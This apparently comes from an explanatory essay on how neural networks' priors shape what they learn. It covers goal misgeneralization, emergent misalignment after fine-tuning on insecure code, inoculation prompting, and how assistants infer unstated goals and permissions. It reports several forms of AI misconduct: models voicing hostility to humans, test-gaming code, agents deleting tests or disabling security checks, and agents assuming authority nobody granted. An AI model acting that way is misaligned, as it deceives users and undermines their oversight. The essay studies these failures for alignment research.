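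The post's better argument concerns the network's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a network has three parameters, each between 0 and 1, so that every possible network is a point in a cube. If a goal requires one parameter to lie within a band 0.01 wide, 1 per cent of the cube produces that goal. If another goal requires two parameters to lie within such bands, only 0.01 per cent does. A network picked at random is therefore 100 times as likely to have the first goal as the second. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which a function that places more conditions on the parameters occupies a smaller volume and so has a lower prior probability. Mingard and colleagues estimated such volumes by setting parameters at random and counting the resulting functions.

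This gives a second meaning of "simple". A goal has *parameter simplicity* if a large share of the possible parameter settings produce it. Taking −log₂ of the shares converts them into description lengths of about 6.6 bits for the first goal and 13.3 for the second. The description language is now the network itself, which nobody chose with people's goals in mind. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that when several cues fit the labels equally well, networks tend to rely on the one with more solutions in parameter space, such as colour rather than orientation.

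By this measure, going right is plausibly simpler than getting the coin, because a network can go right without recognising a coin. But the post only proposes experiments to test this idea, and there are other explanations. Langosco and colleagues point out that an unintended goal may be easier to learn because it provides feedback more often. They trained a network to open chests when keys were scarce, then gave it twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A commenter on the post suspects that the cause is the order in which a network learns things. This fits one of the post's examples, in which an agent rewarded for chopping down trees first chopped indiscriminately and only later learned to leave enough standing for the forest to regrow.

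### A few coins in other places

A small amount of the right evidence can overcome this prior. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level during training, yet the network learned to find coins anywhere.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains such changes with the two-part code that solvers use on grid puzzles, in which a longer rule is worthwhile if it saves more bits than it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "get the coin" takes a network 1,000 more bits to encode than "go to the end", and that each level where the simple goal fails takes 5 bits to correct. "Get the coin" then gives the shorter total code if there are more than 200 such levels.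 Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, well above that threshold.

Marty and colleagues also predict that less data is sometimes safer. If the unreliable cue is more complicated than the reliable one, a small training set may not make it worth learning.

Variation doesn't always work so quickly. When Langosco and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse to cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner even after they varied the cheese's position within a small region there. It stopped relying on the corner only when the region was quite large. Perhaps heading for the corner still worked well enough because it took the mouse close to the cheese.

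### Bad advice on one subject

The training sets for language models can have the same gap. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning to the user. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new coding requests. It also sometimes responded to ordinary questions unrelated to code by saying that AIs should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with none from the original model. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50 per cent.

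The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It also occurs after training on bad advice about a single subject. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8 per cent of a model's answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 per cent after bad financial advice and 27.3 per cent after bad sports advice.

At least two lessons fit the 6,000 examples. One is to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, and the other is to be an assistant that harms people. The examples contain no questions about history or boredom, so they can't rule out the second. Evans (2025) suggested much the same explanation in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, that training encourages malice in one area with no offsetting pressure to stay aligned elsewhere.

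Researchers did not expect this. Before publishing, the team showed people in the field a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising they would find each one. According to the team, quoted by Boing Boing (2025), those surveyed found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. The experts' own prior about how networks generalise gave too little weight to the broad lesson.

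### Why the narrow lesson costs more

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigated which lesson a network tends to learn. It showed that a model can learn the narrow lesson alone when training includes a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned the broad lesson.

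They compared the two solutions on *efficiency*, which is how well a solution fits the training data for a given size of change to the model, and *stability*, which is how well it keeps fitting when disturbed slightly. The broad solution did better on both. When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model drifted back to the broad one. Further training on the same data therefore undid the narrow solution, which the developers might have expected the model to learn.

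Both measures are related to parameter simplicity. A stable solution has many other good solutions around it, so it occupies more of the space. Efficiency matters because fine-tuning starts from an existing model and tends to make small changes. As a rough model, we can write this as a prior over changes:

P(change) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the size of the change to the parameters and σ sets how quickly larger changes become improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ is 0.1, and that fitting the data takes a change of size 1 for the broad lesson and 1.5 for the narrow one. The odds in favour of the broad lesson are then e^62.5, or about 2^90, to 1, which means the narrow lesson takes about 90 more bits to encode.

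"Give bad medical advice" is only one word longer than "give bad advice", but the extra word requires the network to detect when a question is about medicine and behave differently when it is. A lesson that is easy to state in English can therefore be hard for a network to learn, and a developer who judges lessons by how easy they are to state may wrongly predict which one the network will learn.

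The broad lesson may be easy for a model to learn because the model already contains most of it. If it has read a great deal about malicious characters, "be like that" is a short instruction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the original model's internal activity that training on bad data from each of four unrelated subjects draws on. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any training, produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4 per cent.

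Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model simply takes on an evil character. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's internal activity. The trained model's answers tended to be less harmful as that distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73. Giving the original model an evil persona in its prompt produced no such pattern. They also found that directions extracted from one trained model don't always work in another. In one case, removing the direction associated with insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice *more* misaligned. What a model learns in training therefore affects its behavior well beyond the subject of the training data, but unevenly, and how far the effect extends depends on the data.

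### Length, format and the starting model

Some of the striking results depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but they question how robust it is, and they could not reliably find the internal warning signs that others had reported.

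The format of the training data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, even though a description of the lesson in each dataset would not have changed.

Training on harmless data can also cause some misalignment. According to *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, 5.88 per cent of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted ones caused some too. A model is unlikely to infer malice from good chemistry answers, so part of the effect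 may come from losing earlier safety training. The scoring is also a weak point, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when different AI judges score the same answers.

The starting model is also part of the prior. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores between questions from the model's internal activity before the bad training began. They also varied the learning rate in several ways while training a model on risky financial advice, looking for a run that fitted the data as well but did less damage elsewhere. With enough test questions, the damage differed by at most about 2 to 5 points out of 100 between runs that fitted the data equally well. This result agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that training doesn't reach the narrow solution by itself, but it comes from one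 model and one dataset.

Other models are much less susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training early often avoided it. Betley and colleagues had doubted, based on their own training runs, that stopping early would be a simple remedy. The late appearance counts slightly against the view that the broad lesson is the simpler one, since we might expect a network to learn the simpler lesson first. But a network may instead learn a rough version of the task first and find the simplest complete solution later.

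### Explaining the bad behaviour in advance

If the prior favours the wrong lesson, developers can try to change the prior or change what the examples are evidence for. Betley and colleagues found a hint of this in one of their controls. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The broad misalignment disappeared on the standard questions.

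Suppose a well-meaning assistant would put a security flaw in 5 per cent of its programs and a malicious assistant would do so in 90 per cent. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, and 6,000 of them would overwhelm any realistic prior. But if the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants would write it 90 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the same code is no longer evidence of malice.

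*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general method. During training, the researchers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

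The same technique worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers for three datasets, one of which consisted only of unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow tasks.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. The wording has to describe the behaviour. A placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention flaws in the code had no effect. In another test, they first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, presumably only because it had learned about Bob. A similar instruction about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

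Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data in a paper with the same main title. In one, every programming answer cheated by returning the value that the visible test expected. They added an instruction asking for code that passes that test and fails on other inputs. With two of the four wordings they tried, the model solved more problems properly after training on these answers than it had before.

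They also found that the instructions that best produced the bad behaviour before training usually prevented it best afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet they still worked as inoculations. This is hard to explain by surprise, unless the instructions made cheating more likely by an amount too small to show up in the answers. The method can also be sensitive to wording. One instruction was to act as though the user's solution was right, and changing its first word from "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Anthropic adds that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

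### When does the explanation apply?

An inoculated model has learned to behave badly only in some circumstances, but the training data don't fully determine which. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested models that seemed safe by asking them questions in a form that resembled their training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
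|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user asked for (GPT-4.1) | near zero | 7.1% |

The third row is the control that had seemed to remove the problem. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

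After inoculation, prompts that resemble the training instruction can still trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler, with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at test time, most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler. With the original instruction, they nearly always did. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has similar wording but the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the bad behaviour when it produces internal activity in the model closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did.

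The developers meant "behave this way only when told to", but the training data also fits "behave this way when the prompt looks roughly like this", and some models evidently learned something closer to the second rule. Inoculation has moved the ambiguity from what to do to when to do it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested marking the bad examples with a newly invented word, phrased in several ways, and negating the prompt often still brought the behaviour back.

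Supplying context can therefore achieve much of what a better prior would, and it takes only a sentence. But developers have to know which behaviour to name, and the network still uses its own prior to decide how far the context extends. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself under the instruction, the exact instruction still triggered misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. The CoinRun results suggest adding examples that pair a similar-looking prompt with good behaviour, since the two rules disagree on those cases.

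## Everyday requests to deployed assistants

Training examples leave open what a model will learn, so companies also write down how they want their models to behave. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. These constraints apply whatever the user wants. Requests that leave the user's wishes open need a different kind of rule, and OpenAI has published many such rules.

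### What OpenAI tells its models to assume

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to assume that a user has goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", means well, and weakly prefers things like kindness and truth. OpenAI calls these assumptions "implicit biases", and they amount to a prior stated in ordinary language. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and explains that a model rarely knows a user's full situation.

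Sometimes the user gives no instruction, and the model must rely on the prior alone. OpenAI expects it to guess that someone who pastes in an error message wants an explanation, and that someone who pastes in code with failing tests wants a fix.

Models should consider the intention behind a request as well as its wording, since a user may have left out a "not". They can be liberal in working out what the user wants, but they must be much stricter about what they do on the user's behalf, and they shouldn't pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model can suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague itself.

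OpenAI also sets how much evidence it takes to override a default. For many defaults a hint is enough, so asking for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. These defaults work like an ordinary prior, which any relevant evidence can shift. Others, such as the default against lying, are closer to rules because only an explicit instruction can override them.

Whether the model should ask first depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption, because the user can easily correct it. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead so the user can recover them. It can take steps that the request logically requires without approval, but it should ask before going further. When it is still unsure, it should choose something acceptable under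 every plausible reading.

These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in August 2026 that mainly covered other subjects, such as how models should treat teenagers and handle false premises. OpenAI usually writes the rules to describe how its models should behave up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that its current models don't yet follow all of them.

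### "Make the tests pass"

Suppose three tests are failing and a developer tells a coding agent to "make the tests pass." The developer might want the agent to correct the code, or to update the tests if they are out of date. Or the developer might only want the failures gone before a demonstration and not care how.

"No failing tests, by any means" is the shortest of the three goals, because the other two add a condition about how the tests should come to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three goals take 14, 16 and 10 bits to describe, with the shortest listed last. A simplicity prior then gives the shortest goal a probability of 93 per cent. The easiest way to achieve that goal is to delete the three tests.

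A prior based on what most users want would be very different. Suppose that of every 100 developers who type this request, 85 want the code corrected, 13 want the tests updated and 2 don't care how the failures go away. An agent with this prior would correct the code.

Now suppose the agent reads in the project's history that the same developer changed a function yesterday and described the change as "prices now include tax". All three failing tests expect prices without tax. If 60 per cent of developers who want their tests updated have just made a change like this, compared with 3 per cent of the others, finding the change makes the odds that this developer wants the tests updated 20 times higher.

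| What the developer wants | Shortest reading | Most common users | This project and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failing tests, by any means | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct the code | 6% | 85% | 24% |
| Update the tests | 1% | 13% | 75% |

The most probable goal depends on who made the change. If a colleague had made it, the developer might think the change was the mistake. If the history then favoured updating the tests by only 4 to 1, correcting the code would again be the most probable goal, at 61 per cent.

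The agent should consider the consequences of a wrong guess as well as which goal is most probable. Suppose that wrongly updating the tests hides a bug that later takes an hour to find, while wrongly changing the code removes the tax and wastes ten minutes of the developer's time. With the probabilities in the last column, updating the tests without comment wastes about 15 minutes on average, and changing the code wastes 7.5. Asking a question takes two minutes, so it is better than either.

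The agent could also update the tests and tell the developer that it assumed the tax change was deliberate. If the developer reads this and can undo a wrong guess in five minutes, the expected time lost falls to 1.2 minutes, which is less than with asking. Stating an assumption, if the developer reads it, reduces the time lost to a wrong guess but doesn't make the guess more accurate.

Deleting the tests is a poor choice even for an agent that starts with the simplicity prior. A proper repair would satisfy both a developer who wants one and a developer who only wants the failures gone, while deleting the tests would satisfy only the second. OpenAI's advice to look for an action that suits every plausible reading would therefore help here even if the prior were badly wrong.

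### How often do models guess correctly?

Yang and colleagues' study of omitted requirements, described in the opening section, measured how well models fill gaps when they can't ask. They gathered requirements that developers might plausibly have from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of models' errors, and kept only those that at least one of three people considered important. The models were 22.6 per cent less accurate on average when the prompt left a requirement out. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7 per cent of the omitted requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B.

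The models also guessed 65.2 per cent of the requirements that came from existing developers' prompts, so developers often spell out what a model would do anyway. But writing down every requirement isn't a solution, because the models followed requirements less reliably as the researchers added more to a prompt, and performance fell by up to 19 per cent. A method that chose which requirements to include could shorten prompts by 43 per cent and still improve performance.

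Developers do best when they know the model's prior and use the prompt to state the requirements it would otherwise get wrong. This is hard to keep up because the prior changes between versions. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements became more than 20 per cent less likely to be met, almost twice the share for stated ones.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

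*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to remove much of the detail from 500 real problem reports from Python projects. Six models then tried to solve the problems with the full reports, with the shortened ones, and with the shortened ones plus a simulated user who could answer questions.

The models went ahead without asking questions unless they were told to ask. Requiring them to ask raised their success rates by up to 74 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 then did 89 per cent as well as it had with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B did 54 per cent as well.

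Much of the difficulty was recognising when to ask a question. Even when the researchers encouraged the models to ask, only Claude Sonnet 4 (89 per cent accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84 per cent) were good at telling shortened reports from complete ones. The shortened reports were also vaguer than most vague reports that people write, which more often include code or error messages. Gaps in real reports may therefore be harder to notice, though they may also do less damage.

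Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from its own knowledge. The projects are public, so it may have learned about them in training. Such knowledge is an excellent prior for a well-known project but doesn't help with a company's private code.

Those models are now old. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 341 vague requests for games, small apps and websites. The models questioned a simulated user and then wrote a document describing what the user wanted. Asking questions consistently improved the documents and also helped with the code that followed. But the models that asked the most effective questions didn't necessarily write the best documents. Running a model inside a coding agent made its questions more effective but didn't improve the documents further.

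A model can ask a clarifying question and then not use the answer. In the Ambig-SWE tests, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, was told, and then searched the project for them anyway. It solved 52.4 per cent of the problems where it had obtained this information and 55.4 per cent of those where it had not.

### Goals the user never stated

A user who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent may expect it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. Paying immediately from the user's current account may overdraw it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether models can detect such hidden goals.

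The researchers created 500 planning puzzles in five settings, such as stacking blocks or directing planetary rovers. In each puzzle, a simulated person has several goals but has told the robot only some of them, and also has false beliefs about the starting situation. A language model receives the actual starting situation, the one the person believes in, and the plan the person expects the robot to follow. It then has to list all the person's goals.

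The plan gives clues to unstated goals. If it includes calibrating a camera but no stated goal involves a photograph, the person probably wants one. But a plan also has side effects, so a block may end up on the table only because it was in the way, not because the person wants it there. The model therefore needs a prior over how many goals people leave unstated. If the prior favors few, the model will miss goals, and if it favors many, the model will mistake side effects for goals.

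None of the models asked a question when the prompt only told them to list the goals. This is weak evidence about how they would behave in conversation, since the prompt called for an answer. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first, and another language model answered for the person. The table shows how often two of the models listed every goal without adding any. The final request was worded the same way each time.

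| Setting | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Children's snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions greatly improved Gemma's results with blocks but made Qwen's worse in four of the five settings. One reason is that, after questions, both models more often added goals the person didn't have. The share of answers with such goals rose from 11 to 36 per cent for Qwen and from 17 to 33 per cent for Gemma.

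The simulated person's answers were partly to blame, because they sometimes gave wrong information, such as that the list of stated goals was complete, and sometimes just listed all the goals. Sikes and Sreedharan also used fairly small open models, so the success rates are weak evidence about the strongest assistants of late 2026. But the errors show that an assistant can respond to signs of an unstated wish by inventing too many wishes.

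### What people leave out when they talk to robots

People are systematic about what they leave out of instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed people demonstrations of household tasks and had them write the instruction they would give to another person. For longer tasks, people compressed their instructions more. They relied on what the listener could see and grouped several movements together, as in "I want the objects sorted by color".

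The researchers measured what such instructions leave out by breaking each task into movements, each with an action, an object and a destination. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" involves two movements, and so six pieces of information, but gives only four because it names neither destination. An instruction to put the mug in the left-hand bin and the cup in the right-hand one gives all six, but the robot has to look around to work out which bins those are.

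They then tested three robot-control models on 120 tasks. The models did fairly well when they had to identify an object or place by looking. They did much worse when an instruction left out part of the task or didn't break it into separate movements, especially when the task was complex. The models are therefore worst at filling gaps in long tasks, where people rely most on the listener to fill them. The models had learned from short commands with a regular structure, so their prior came from how robot datasets are written rather than how people speak to one another.

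The robots sometimes failed even with complete instructions. They were more reliable when they received the movements one at a time, so some apparent misunderstandings are failures to carry out a task the robot understood.

A robot can also fill some gaps in its instructions by exploring. Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, gave a four-legged robot 15 tasks in three real places. In one task, it had to find "the barrel with the hazardous content" without knowing where the barrels were or what made one hazardous. It found three candidates, ruled out one that wasn't a barrel, pulled tarpaulins off the other two and read the signs underneath.

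The robot uses a language model to generate ideas about what might matter, then checks each one against what it finds. If it can't find a "red backpack", it may look for a "backpack" and then a "bag". It also keeps a list of ideas it has ruled out. The robot's success rate was within 7 percentage points of an ideal version's and more than four times that of a language-model planner that got no feedback from its surroundings. Building a detailed map first and then searching it for the answer worked about a third as well, because it is unclear what to record until the task's requirements are known.

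The coding agent that read the project's history did something similar. OpenAI also tells its models to look for missing information in the context, in files or on the web before asking the user. But exploring can answer only questions about the world, such as which barrel is hazardous, and not whether the user wanted red or white sauce.

### Whose habits should the prior follow?

OpenAI's "average, reasonable human being" is a sensible starting point when an assistant knows nothing about the user. But if 80 per cent of people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York and the rest mean the one in Minnesota, an assistant that always assumes New York is wrong only 20 per cent of the time, yet wrong every time for the people who mean Minnesota.

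The assistant can do better by combining the average with the user's own history. Suppose it treats the population as equivalent to two past requests from this user. Then

P(New York) = (2 × 0.8 + past requests meaning New York) / (2 + all past requests)

A new user who means Minnesota has to correct the assistant twice before it guesses Minnesota. The probability of New York is still 53 per cent after the first correction and falls to 40 per cent after the second.

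The same formula makes the assistant slow to adapt when a user's circumstances change. Suppose the user asks about Rochester, Minnesota, 50 times and then moves to New York. The assistant would need 49 requests about the new city before it preferred that one. If it counted only the ten most recent requests, five would be enough, but it would also lose track sooner of wishes that come up only once or twice a year.

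An assistant can make this worse by learning from its own guesses. Suppose a user who meant Minnesota always accepts an answer about Minnesota without comment, while a user who meant New York says nothing half the time and looks elsewhere. Silence is then only 2-to-1 evidence for Minnesota, and an assistant that records each silence as a stated preference will become far too confident. When users would accept either default, such as two ways of formatting a document, their silence is hardly evidence of a preference. CLIPS, the system that fetched keys, avoided a related mistake by not counting its own moves as evidence of the player's goal.

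One of OpenAI's examples shows both the value and the risk of using a user's history to infer their goals. A user who is fed up at work asks for a resignation letter. The model has a record that the user's priorities include saving for a home and keeping a stable income, so it points out the conflict before drafting the letter. That would help someone who was acting on impulse. But people's priorities change, and a user who has thought it over has to defend the decision against outdated priorities before getting the letter. OpenAI does tell the model to respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern. The model could raise the same concern with less friction by writing the letter and adding a sentence about saving for a home.

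People also differ in how much they can tell an assistant. Chen and colleagues based their simulated users on three kinds of developer found in real conversations with coding agents. Expert users answered questions efficiently, so their conversations were short. Vague users had longer conversations but gave little information. The third kind changed their requirements along the way, so new information often came late. The models' performance varied substantially across the three kinds of user.

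A personal prior helps most with vague users, because they can't supply what the assistant needs by answering questions. If the assistant has no record of such a user, the project's conventions may be a better guide than the average person's preferences, since people who work on the same code tend to share conventions. When users change their minds, even the first half of the conversation may be out of date.

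### Readings that widen an assistant's authority

If a test suite includes a security check, an agent told to "make the tests pass" could read this as permission to switch the check off, because the tests would then pass. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving them more permission than anyone intended.

An assistant that correctly infers a user's goal can still misjudge what the user will allow in pursuing it. For example, an agent might disable a security check to make a developer's tests pass. A prior over goals could be perfectly accurate about how many developers want their tests to pass, but that is no evidence that they would let an agent disable the check.

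There are good reasons to give a low prior probability to readings that grant the assistant an unusual power. People usually mention it when they hand over such a power, so leaving it out is some evidence that they didn't mean to. A persistent agent also has many chances to misjudge its permissions. Suppose it gets stuck and considers 20 steps that the user hasn't allowed, with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging each one to be allowed. The chance that it misjudges at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. An agent that keeps looking for a way to finish will therefore tend to select steps that it has wrongly judged to be allowed.

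The harm from wrongly assuming permission can also far outweigh the benefit of acting without asking. Suppose a step saves the user ten minutes if it is allowed and loses them 1,000 minutes if it isn't. The agent should then take the step without asking only if it is more than 99 per cent sure it has permission. If the step weakens the monitoring that people would use to notice a mistake, the harm could be much greater, because there may be nobody able to correct the mistake.

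Lowering the prior may not be enough, because a long task gives an agent many small hints, which it could add up to near certainty. If each hint favours permission by 2 to 1 and the agent treats them as independent, ten hints multiply the odds by 1,024, raising a prior of 1 per cent to a posterior of about 91 per cent. Many of those hints may come from the same source, such as the user's evident hurry to finish, so the agent shouldn't treat them as independent.

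OpenAI's rule on *scope of autonomy*, the agreed limits on what an agent may do, requires the agent to stay within those limits even if a step outside them seems to be in the user's best interest. Only the user or developer can widen the scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model says it assumes the user would prefer a non-stop flight, confirms the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 budget, and needs a clear "yes" before it books anything.

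The request for permission also has to be specific. Almost any developer would say yes to "Shall I continue fixing the tests?", including those who would object to losing the security check, so the answer would barely change the odds that this developer objects. "May I switch off the security check?" would separate the developers who object from those who don't.
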